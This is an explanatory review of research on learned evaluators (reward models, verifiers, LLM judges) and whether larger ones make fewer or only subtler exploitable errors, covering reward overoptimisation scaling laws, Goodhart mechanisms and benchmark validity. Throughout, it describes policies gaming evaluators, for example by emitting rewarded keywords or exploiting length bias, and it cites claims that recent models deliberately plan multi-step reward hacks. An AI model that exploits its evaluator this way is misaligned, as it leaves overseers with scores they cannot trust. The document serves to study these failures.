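# Do larger learned evaluators make fewer errors or only subtler ones?

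## Learned evaluators and the ways they can be wrong

A learned evaluator is a trained model whose output people use to score, rank, accept or reject something, usually the work of another model, called the policy. Developers rely on learned evaluators because human grading is slow and expensive, and a language model can write far more than any team could read. Every evaluator makes mistakes, and some are exploitable, meaning that a policy or an attacker can find outputs that trigger them through search or training. Trained models generally improve with size, but a larger evaluator isn't necessarily safer to optimise against, because its remaining mistakes might be as easy to exploit as before, or harder for people to notice.

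### Kinds of evaluator

A reward model gives each response a single score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual way to train one. Developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one in each pair. They add a small layer to a language model so that it outputs a score, then train it to score the preferred response higher. If the two scores are r₁ and r₂, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers the first response is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. A high score reflects what labellers tended to prefer, which is not necessarily what is true.

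Verifiers check whether an answer is correct, mostly in mathematics and code. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, so a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer is labeled as good in its training data. A process reward model learns from labels on individual steps. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) distinguishes discriminative verifiers, which output a confidence score, from generative verifiers, which write a critique. One way to train a generative verifier is to sample many written attempts and fine-tune only on those that lead to correct results.

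A judge is a language model that receives its grading instructions in words. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a function of the samples under evaluation and a context, which holds the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. It returns an absolute grade for one sample, a preference between two, or a ranking of more. The designer can change its standards by rewriting the prompt, without further training. Some judges are given a reference answer, and the rest have to rely on their own understanding of the task.

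Safety classifiers sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) built classifiers by replacing a language model's final output layer with a classification layer and fine-tuning the result on 20,000 labelled examples.

Much of the evidence on size and robustness comes from image classifiers, which don't grade work but allow much cleaner experiments. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic set-up, in which the attacker tries to cause a misclassification by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, and the researcher reports accuracy. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that such a limit makes robustness computable in principle. The attacker can also follow the model's gradient back to the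 pixels. Text is harder to work with because words are discrete, nobody agrees on which changes to allow, and another language model often has to decide whether an output is harmful. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini remarked that the field knows more about evaluating the robustness of image classifiers than about anything else. But the image experiments differ from the problem of learned evaluators, because a policy that writes essays has no equivalent of an invisible change to pixels.

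### How optimisation finds the errors

Developers use reward models to supply the training signal in reinforcement learning, to select examples for further imitation, and to steer a model's output during use. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes the result as a "semi-adversarial dynamic" in which the policy can earn a high reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, even though no one intended an attack.

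The simplest version is best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all with the evaluator, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the evaluator overrates a bad response, that response may be the one kept.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy. The policy writes a batch of responses, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation (Gupta and Joshi, 2026, *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors). If the policy writes eight wrong answers to one problem and the evaluator mistakenly accepts one, the accepted answer gets a value of about +2.6 and the other seven about −0.4 each. The update pushes the policy towards the answer that the evaluator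 got wrong, and the next batch probably contains more like it.

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far optimisation has moved a policy. It is the average, over responses drawn from the optimised policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under that policy and its probability under the original one. A value of zero means no change. Suppose a policy writes long answers half the time, and training against an evaluator that overrates length raises this to 90%. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the square root of the KL divergence as an optimisation distance d, which is about 0.61 here.

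Best-of-n needs no such measurement, because its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. A pool of 1,000 responses gives about 6 nats, and a pool of 60,000 only about 10. These distances are hard to compare across methods, though. Gao and his co-authors found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Within one method, true quality tends to rise with d and later fall, a pattern known as overoptimisation.

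### What "larger" means

A larger evaluator may have more parameters, be trained on more data, or use more computation for each judgement, and results about one of these may not hold for the others.

Gao and colleagues varied both the size of their reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, models of every size did barely better than chance, so extra parameters couldn't make up for missing labels. They guessed that two reward models with the same loss on held-out data would resist optimisation equally well, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, but described their evidence for this as weak.

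Computation per judgement can grow while the model stays the same. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) raised the number of times its system rechecked each suspected error from 1 to 30. The number of verifiers can also grow, and *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports gains of up to 8.5% over the best single verifier from combining several. But *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that extra judges can raise the chance of accepting a wrong answer when the judges share blind spots.

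Parameter count is also a poor guide when comparing judges from different model families. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small policies on school mathematics against judges that saw no reference answer. Judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families lost between 37% and 85% of their initial ability to reject wrong answers. Because judges of similar size varied this much, we can learn little about the effect of size by comparing a large model from one developer with a small one from another.

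A further dispute is whether to look at an evaluator's own ability or its lead over the policy. Wang calls these the judge account and the gap account. In two comparisons Wang specified in advance, the policy fooled the judge sooner in the pairing with the larger capability gap, the opposite of what the gap account predicts. But there were only twelve pairings of judge and policy, too few to separate the two accounts statistically, and nearly all used a judge at least as large as the policy. None had a policy well ahead of its judge, which is the case that worries people most.

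### Error rate, severity and detectability

Error rate is the share of cases an evaluator misjudges on a stated distribution of inputs. It counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections together, but a policy can exploit only the wrong acceptances. *SLMJury* (2026) found that wrong acceptances made up roughly 60 to 65% of the errors of its three best judges.

An error's severity is how much true quality is lost when a policy exploits it. Severity can be unrelated to the error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, yet a 7-billion-parameter policy still reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. In another experiment, the checker systematically rewarded the keyword "python" by mistake, and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. A policy can easily learn to write a rewarded keyword,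 but it can't learn to trigger random errors.

Detectability is how likely a stated independent checker is to notice an error with a stated amount of effort. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. This is a total failure because the response contains no answer, but a one-line filter on length would catch it. Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge accepted a solution to a problem in which three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy derived all three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41. A calculator would expose this error immediately, but a reader who is skimming may well miss it.

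*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) reports a worse case. A program that should merge touching intervals also merged (1, 2) with (3, 4), which don't touch. The judge's written explanation cited the faulty line as a reason for full marks. The program passed every test available to the search, but hidden tests with random inputs exposed the fault on the first try. Whether this error was subtle depends entirely on which tests one has, so it makes little sense to call an evaluator's errors subtle without saying what was used to check for them.

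A long search can find an evaluator's errors even when they are rare. If an evaluator wrongly accepts 1% of a policy's responses, the chance that 1,000 independent responses include at least one wrong acceptance is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% lowers that chance to about 9.5%, but it rises again to about 63% with 10,000 responses and to nearly 100% with 100,000. When the error rate is a hundred times lower, a search can be roughly a hundred times longer at the same risk.

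A wrong response that the evaluator accepts won't necessarily be selected. On an easy prompt, the few bad responses compete with hundreds of good ones. On a hard prompt, where the policy is right once in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator with the 1% false-acceptance rate accepts about ten wrong responses and one right one, so a random pick from the accepted responses is wrong about nine times in ten. Evaluators tend to matter most on hard prompts like this.

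The calculation also assumes a fixed error rate, but the rate varies with the generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak generator and only 17% from a strong one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the generator changes.

### Rival claims about size

The optimistic view is that larger evaluators simply make fewer errors. Its best-known source is Gao and colleagues, who found that the coefficient describing how badly heavy optimisation hurts true quality shrank steadily as their reward models grew. They read this as "smooth improvements in model robustness". If they are right, a policy or an attacker should gain less from exploiting each larger model. They also cautioned, in a caveat quoted less often, that their policies were too weak to manipulate the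 reward model deliberately and that the trend may break once policies can.

Others expect errors to become fewer but harder to notice, so that as the error rate falls, a fixed checker also catches a smaller share of the errors that remain. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) write in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that mistakes become harder to find as models become more capable, though they mostly assume this rather than measure it. Their measurements do show that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would matter a great deal if the checker is itself a model.

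Another view is that gross errors persist at every size. The research nonprofit FAR.AI defended it in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which argues that when a main system learns from a helper, such as a reward model, it will exploit the helper's weaknesses. As evidence that such weaknesses need not vanish at human-level capability, FAR.AI cites KataGo, a superhuman Go program that lost 97% of games to an adversary trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computation. FAR.AI grants that capability often improves robustness, but questions whether it ever improves it enough. If this view is right, a modest search will find a crude input that fools even the largest evaluator, and a falling average error rate is no evidence against that.

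*HARVE* (2026) supports the same view with eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, several of which did worse than chance on particular attacks. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than a 3-billion-parameter one on most categories. Because the two come from different families, this comparison shows that greater size doesn't guarantee better performance, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

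The last claim is that larger evaluators make new kinds of error. If so, a larger evaluator will get some cases wrong that a small one judges correctly, because of something the larger one has learned to do. Howe and colleagues point to a plausible example in earlier work, where attacks that fill the prompt with misleading examples often succeed more against larger models with longer context windows, presumably because those models learn better from examples. The policies being evaluated also change. The forum post *reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* argues that earlier models found exploits by accident, while recent ones reason about how developers evaluate them and plan exploits in several steps. Such a policy could find existing errors that no random search would have found.

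Gozel compared a frontier judge with a smaller judge from the same developer on the interval task. An ordinary search produced wrong programs that scored well with the frontier judge 90 and 93 times out of 96 in two runs, but only 4 times out of 96 in a single run with the smaller judge. This isn't clear evidence of a new error in a larger model, because the frontier judge was also worse at solving the task. It succeeded in one of three attempts, while the smaller judge succeeded in all three. Gozel concludes that reliability depends on the judge and the task together and doesn't follow the model's tier. It is hard to conclude more from one task and a single run of the smaller judge.

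## Measuring errors on ordinary test sets

The standard test of a reward model takes a prompt and two responses, one marked as better by people or an answer key, and checks whether the model scores that one higher. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing would get 50%. Some benchmarks use one good response and three bad ones, and count a success only if the model scores the good one highest. Random guessing would then get 25%, and the same model usually scores much lower than it does on pairs.

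Many studies of model size report test loss instead, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled answer. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the model scores the right response one point higher, 0.05 if it scores the right response three points higher, and 3.05 if it scores the wrong one three points higher. Loss can therefore rise without any new mistakes. A model that is right on 75% of pairs has an average loss of 0.56 if the two scores always differ by one point, and 0.80 if they always differ by three.

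Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained reward models from six sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, on the same 90% of a public set of about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on the rest. Accuracy rose from 83.9% at 0.6 billion parameters (0.6B) to 93.5% at 32B, so the largest model made about 60% fewer errors than the smallest. But the 4B and 8B models tied at 90.3%, and the 0.3-point gain from 14B to 32B is within sampling noise for a test of this size.

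Those test pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, but a policy under training soon produces text unlike either. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained 1B, 8B and 14B reward models for generated video and tested them on held-out videos of the familiar kind and on videos from other generators. Going from 1B to 14B improved judgments of whether a video matched its prompt by 1.4 points on familiar videos and 6.8 on unfamiliar ones. For physical errors and deformed bodies, the gains were 2.3 and 4.1 points. Most of the improvement came between 1B and 8B. At least for video, a test on familiar data can understate the benefit of a larger model.

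### The test set decides whether size helps

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, covered a much wider range of model sizes and kinds of test. They took their training data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. For each question, they paired two answers with different net votes and treated the higher-voted one as preferred, which gave about 15 million pairs. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 72B parameters on these pairs with the same learning rate and batch size, used each pair only once, and tracked the loss on twelve test sets from other sources.

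Three of the test sets contain responses that look good but have flaws such as a planted factual error, missing content or an answer to a different question. Loss on these fell as a power law at every model size, meaning that each doubling of the training data cut it by roughly the same proportion. Wang and colleagues call these tests adversarial and suggest that the weaknesses policies exploit may come from too little training data. The tests are too easy to establish that, because they use flawed responses written in advance, without a search for the weak points of the model under test. A falling loss shows that the model handles known tricks better, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle tricks found by such a search.

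Six more test sets have objectively correct answers, in mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. The 1.5B model didn't improve on any of them, however much data it was trained on. The 7B model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, including a set of graduate-level science questions. Only the 72B model improved on all six.

On subjective preferences, more training data didn't help at any model size, and the loss sometimes rose. These tests used votes from Chatbot Arena (a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers), labels from trained annotators, and labels from GPT-4. The 7B and 72B models did about equally well.

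Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned 7B and 72B models on a separate set of 800,000 preference pairs, without the Stack Exchange stage. The two models share a family and a dataset, so the comparison isolates the effect of size fairly well.

| Test set | 7B accuracy | 72B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 76.6% | 87.8% |
| Knowledge questions from many subjects | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Responses with planted factual errors | 82.2% | 85.7% |
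| Human votes from Chatbot Arena | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| Harmlessness, labelled mainly by GPT-4 | 62.9% | 60.5% |

The larger model makes about half as many errors on mathematics but does slightly worse on harmlessness, so the conclusion about size depends on the test set.

Style explains part of the result on subjective preferences. Early in training, the Stack Exchange models were right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose when the shorter answer was preferred and held steady when the longer one was. The models also relied less on length as data and model size increased. But Chatbot Arena visitors and GPT-4 often favour long, heavily formatted answers, so a model that no longer favours them scores lower against their labels. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and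 formatting, the 72B model beat the 7B model, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind. A larger evaluator can therefore score no better on a test because it relies less on length and formatting than the test's labellers do.

This can't be the whole explanation. The adjustment barely changed the results on the trained annotators' labels, and more training data brought no improvement even after the adjustment, which the paper leaves as an open question. Growing confidence could raise the loss without adding errors, but the adjustment also refits the scale of the scores, which should remove most of that effect. Label noise probably matters too. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect evaluator scores 75%, and a true gain of 10 points is measured as only 5. Such noise is plausible, because raw agreement was only 55% when Lian and colleagues had five people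 compare the same pairs of videos.

### Why a 7B model sometimes beats a 20B one

Many small reward models beat larger ones in published rankings. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) names two families where this happens, InternLM2 and Skywork, and contrasts them with the paper's own models, which write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. The paper averages accuracy over three benchmarks: RewardBench, which covers chat, reasoning and safety; RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to small errors and resistance to being swayed by style; and RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

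Chen and colleagues' models, built on Qwen2.5, averaged 73.9% at 7B, 77.8% at 14B and 81.2% at 32B, and improved with size on each benchmark. The larger models also gained more from the same training, relative to their starting scores. Chen and colleagues fit a straight line to these gains and extend it to 72B, but three model sizes are too few to support much extrapolation. Going from 7B to 14B added 10.4 points instead of 3.9 when they started from Qwen models that already had extensive training in reasoning.

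The reversals are weaker evidence than they first appear. InternLM2's 7B reward model averages 73.9% and its 20B model 73.6%. The 20B model is ahead on RewardBench and RM-Bench, and its average is lower only because it trails by four points on RMB. Skywork's 8B model leads its 27B model by a clearer margin, 77.5% to 73.8%, but the smaller model is built on Llama 3.1 and the larger on Gemma 2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

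Differences of this kind easily outweigh size. In Nikulkov's experiment, a reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the same pairs reached 92.6%, 2.3 points above the 8B Qwen3 model and close to the 14B one. The training data can matter even more. Before settling on Stack Exchange, Wang and colleagues trained a 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. It scored 84.4% on RewardBench with Stack Exchange data, 77.0% with Reddit data and 69.0% with Quora data.

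In 2026 results that compare models within one family, larger models mostly score higher. *CodeScaler* (2026) presents reward models for programming with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters, which score 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench. In some comparisons, though, training matters more than size. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, tested a 235B Qwen3 model that was only prompted to judge. It scored 69.8% on pairs, about three points above a 7B verifier. An 8B Qwen3 model with reward-model training scored 70.0%, and its rankings were far more consistent, at 58% against 16% on the benchmark's measure.

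### Does test accuracy predict the trained policy?

Developers use accuracy because it takes little work to measure. The direct check is to train a policy against each reward model and measure how good the resulting policies are. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* did this for nine reward models and needed 12,190 human votes.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, examined how well a reward model's test results predict its performance when it is used to select solutions or train a policy. They worked in mathematics, where answers can be checked against a key, and collected 14 publicly available reward models. Each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions that a policy had written to each problem, and most also served as the reward in reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues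 also measured how far each reward model's scores departed from true accuracy as the pool grew to 1,024 solutions, and called this the degree of overoptimisation. They then built 16 versions of a mathematics test and examined which ones predicted these outcomes.

Scores on the version used in RewardBench explained only 1% to 3% of the variation in overoptimisation. In that test, a person wrote each correct solution and an early version of GPT-4 wrote each wrong one. The human solutions are short, averaging 219 tokens, and the wrong ones tend to be long, so an evaluator that favours short answers scores well. Scores on a test in the style of RM-Bench, with correct and incorrect GPT-4o solutions in several styles, explained 32% to 41%. The best version, which explained 84% to 94%, used three correct and three incorrect solutions from a range of models and counted a success only if every correct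 solution outranked every incorrect one.

This is good evidence that a better test can predict a lot, but the evidence has limits. The reinforcement learning results for one of the two policies ranged only from 26.0% to 30.2% across ten reward models, so correlations with them rest on small differences. The largest reward model had 20B parameters. The test that best predicts overoptimisation is also not the one that best predicts reinforcement learning results. Outside mathematics, the results can be worse. In safety, reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench tended to be worse at selecting responses.

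*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), which is separate from Kim and colleagues' similarly titled paper, also found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance. Reward models of similar accuracy produced quite different policies. The paper gives similar advice to Kim and colleagues, recommending that a fixed budget go toward more responses per prompt rather than more prompts. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues noted in *RewardBench 2* (2025) that progress in evaluating reward models has not brought matching progress in their usefulness, so better benchmarks alone haven't solved the problem.

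Shang, Strauss and colleagues offer an explanation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026). Accuracy counts all misrankings equally, but they don't all affect reinforcement learning equally. If the reward model confuses two responses that both score below the policy's current average, training pushes the policy away from both, so the mistake does little harm. A wrong score for a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect, at least at first. Some mistakes even help. Suppose the best response should get a reward of 1, a common mediocre one 0.8, and everything else −1. With perfectly accurate rewards, the policy first converges on the mediocre response, because it comes up so often, and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy converges directly on the best one.

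They then trained four small policies against 13 reward models each and compared the reward models' accuracy with how much the policies improved. A version of accuracy that ignores misrankings below the policy's average usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Another reward model served as the ground truth in these experiments, so its own errors may be part of why the correlation looks weak.

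Most of these comparisons mix model families, and benchmark scores may be a better guide when choosing between two sizes of the same evaluator. In *CodeScaler*, AceCodeRM-7B scores 9 points below SkyworkRM-8B on RM-Bench, yet the policy trained with it does 4 points better on programming tasks. But CodeScaler's own 1.7B, 4B and 8B models trained policies that scored 35.4%, 37.2% and 38.6%, the same order as the models' benchmark results. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) found a similar order when it trained one 4B policy against Qwen3 judges of different sizes. With one training method, the policy trained against a 4B judge scored 0.85 when graded by that judge and 0.63 when graded by a 32B judge. The policy trained against an 8B judge scored 0.81 with its own judge and 0.65 with the 32B judge. The policy trained against the 32B judge scored 0.69,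 but that figure is probably too high because the same judge did both the training and the final grading.

InternLM2 is a counterexample. Kim and colleagues found that its 7B and 20B models scored 94.9% and 95.1% on the RewardBench version of the mathematics test. When the models picked from 64 solutions generated by the same policy, the 7B model chose correctly 46.0% of the time and the 20B model 41.6%.

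### Equal scores, different evaluators

Machine learning researchers call a model underspecified when several rules fit the training and test data equally well. If every correct solution in a dataset is also the shorter one, a model that checks the mathematics and a model that counts words both score perfectly. Their scores differ only on data where the correct solution is not always the shorter one. Optimising a policy tends to produce such data, because the policy can raise its score by following either rule.

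Two reward models tested by Kim and colleagues come close to this example. On the RewardBench version of the test, a 1.4B model scored 95.1% and InternLM2's 7B model scored 94.9%. Kim and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite only the correct solutions step by step, which made them longer. The 7B model's score fell to 79.3% and the 1.4B model's to 20.2%, far below chance. The 1.4B model had apparently been giving shorter solutions higher scores. When it picked from 64 solutions, it was right 26.2% of the time, the worst result of all 14 models.

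*Helping or Herding?*, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different rewards once they guide a policy, because the policy's responses drift away from that data. Two evaluators with equal test scores may therefore have quite different exploitable errors.

Lian and colleagues identified one way this happens in a reward model trained on videos labelled only as pass or fail. The usual training method pushes the scores of passing videos above those of failing ones but doesn't limit how much passing videos' scores may differ, so the model can give an enormous score to a few that share some irrelevant feature. This doesn't lower accuracy, since every passing video still outscores every failing one, but it does affect reinforcement learning, because a video with an unusually high score pulls the policy strongly towards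 it. When Lian and colleagues added pairs of passing videos labelled as ties to the training data, accuracy barely moved, from 77.6% to 78.3%, but a separate measure of motion quality in the trained generator's videos rose from 0.17 to 0.33, compared with −0.10 for the untrained generator. These results are in tension with the guess by Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal held-out loss are equally resistant to optimisation, although that guess concerned reward models trained in the same way.

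In the Stack Exchange experiment, larger models depended less on length, which suggests that they may rely less on shortcuts. But researchers already suspected length and formatting, which are easy to measure. Finding a shortcut that nobody has thought of requires searching for responses that the evaluator overrates, and testing on a fixed set doesn't include that search.

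## Measuring errors under optimisation by a policy

An experiment that includes this search has to optimise against the evaluator while measuring true quality throughout. Having people judge many thousands of responses is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a second reward model instead. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to train language models on human comparisons. They treated its scores as true quality.

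A policy with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of responses to a wide range of instructions. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one was always labelled "better", which produced 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these and used the rest to measure held-out loss. They then optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-n with pools of up to 60,000 responses and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted all scores to give the unoptimised policy an average of zero, so a negative gold reward means that optimisation made the responses worse.

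One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from a pool of 10 responses, and the gold model scored that answer 0.48. From a pool of 100, the proxy chose a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored far above the sponge but the gold model scored −0.34. Results on single questions are erratic like this, but gold reward averaged over many questions rises smoothly with optimisation and then falls.

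### Two laws for gold reward

Two short formulas describe the path of gold reward R as the optimisation distance d grows:

- for best-of-n, R = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a describes how quickly quality improves at first, and b describes how strongly further optimisation works against that improvement. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying various shapes, without deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small distances. The best-of-n formula, chosen using only results for pools of up to 1,000 responses, correctly predicted the later results for pools of up to 60,000.

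Larger proxies had a smaller b under both methods. In best-of-n, a also changed smoothly with size, while in reinforcement learning a single value of a fit proxies of every size. The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered b by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues don't claim that b would reach 0, where unlimited optimisation would do no harm. Extending the trend would eventually give that value, but results from proxies with at most 3 billion parameters give little reason to expect it.

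### Where the peak falls

The best-of-n formula, R = a·d − b·d², gives the point at which a developer should stop optimising. Its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero at d = a/(2b), where gold reward reaches its maximum of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives the maximum gold score as a/(2b), but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) Beyond this distance, gold reward falls and returns to zero at d = a/b.

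For large pools, the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1. Since d² is this divergence, n is about e^(d² + 1). The table uses made-up coefficients, with a = 1 throughout and b halved to represent a larger evaluator.

| | Smaller evaluator, b = 0.2 | Larger evaluator, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | 2.5 | 5 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| Responses needed to reach the peak | about 1,400 | about 2 × 10¹¹ |
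| Distance at which gold reward is back to zero | 5 | 10 |
| Responses needed to get there | about 2 × 10¹¹ | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

Halving b doubles both the safe distance and the best attainable reward. The pool needed to reach the peak grows by a factor of more than 100 million, to an impractical 200 billion responses per prompt. So for best-of-n, a larger evaluator may put overoptimisation out of practical reach, even though gold reward still eventually turns negative under the formula. The main caveat is that the larger evaluator's peak, at d = 5, lies well outside the range in which anyone checked the formula, since a pool of 60,000 responses corresponds to a distance of only about 3.2.

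Reinforcement learning offers less protection because it can move far from the initial policy without having to draw rare responses by luck. Each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the distance d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Under the reinforcement learning formula, gold reward peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b). With a = 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 2.7 to 4.5 and the return to zero from 7.4 to 12.2. The better evaluator would therefore allow about 1.6 times as many training steps before reaching either point. Under either formula, a larger evaluator delays the failure but doesn't prevent it.

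Developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did no better than stopping training early. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not change the gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Why gold reward falls

Gao and colleagues interpret a and b through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the law into several mechanisms, and the interpretation relies mainly on two of them.

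Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold reward plus independent random noise. A response with a very high proxy score probably has both a high gold reward and high noise. If gold reward and noise are normally distributed around zero, the expected gold reward of a response is its proxy score multiplied by V/(V + W), where V is the variance of gold reward and W the variance of the noise. With equal variances, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected gold reward of 2. The proxy overstates the gain, but expected gold reward still rises with proxy score, so optimisation never lowers it.

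Extremal Goodhart comes from responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the proxy would learn to reward length. Optimisation would then produce answers much longer than any in those comparisons. At such lengths, extra words add nothing or make the answer worse, but the proxy still rewards them, so gold reward can fall.

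Gao and colleagues connect regressional effects with a. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, and the amount by which a falls below that line's slope indicates how much of the apparent gain was noise. They expect b to come mainly from extremal effects. On this reading, the fall in b means that larger proxies make less severe errors on unfamiliar responses, though not necessarily fewer. This is the experiment's best evidence that larger evaluators are safer. A related mechanism, causal Goodhart, would look the same as regressional Goodhart in this data. It arises, for example, when length correlates with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding length alone doesn't improve quality.

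The division between a and b depends on the noise rarely producing very large errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error has light tails, meaning that extreme values are vanishingly rare, loosening the KL penalty lets the best policy reach any level of true quality. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the original model. Noise alone could therefore eliminate the whole gain. A larger evaluator with a lower average error could still be worse to optimise against if its few remaining errors are enormous.

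At the other extreme, some errors do no damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an evaluator that adds the same constant to every score. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so best-of-n picks the same response as it would with the true reward. The damage therefore depends on whether the evaluator's errors correlate with what optimisation favours.

For the same reason, the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues saw isn't the only possible pattern. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four for best-of-n: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. They state that true reward can change direction only once as the pool grows. That seems to need the extra condition that true quality changes direction at most once as proxy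 scores rise. They also trained proxies of just 44 million parameters on labels from a gold model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels flipped. Optimising against some of these proxies improved the responses up to a point, while for others it was best not to optimise at all.

### Labels, held-out loss and policy size

The number of comparisons matters as well as the number of parameters. When Gao and colleagues held the proxy at 12 million parameters and gave it more data, gold reward rose and overoptimisation shrank, though a and b followed less regular trends than they did with size. The data had to be new, since making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one left gold reward unchanged, while a single pass over 8,000 improved it substantially. Held-out losses followed the same pattern, at 0.686 after one pass over the 2,000, 0.684 after four, and 0.655 with the 8,000, where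 guessing gives 0.693. Larger proxies generally gained more from extra data. Gao and colleagues also found that large proxies need about as many comparisons as small ones to start improving, but they mention that other work inside OpenAI contradicted this.

The weak evidence that equal held-out loss means equal resistance to optimisation comes from a plot of each proxy's loss against the gold reward it reached with 1,000 responses, for proxies of different sizes trained on different amounts of data. If equal loss does mean equal resistance, a developer could ignore size and reach the same safety with a smaller model and more labels. But the proxies in the plot shared an architecture, a training method and a source of labels, so it provides little evidence about evaluators that differ in those respects.

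Gao and colleagues also compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, mainly against the 12-million-parameter proxy, and saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, which suggests that the more capable policy didn't find the proxy's errors sooner. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which indicates how far the policy is exploiting the proxy, was almost the same too. The larger policy also moved less in KL over the same number of steps.

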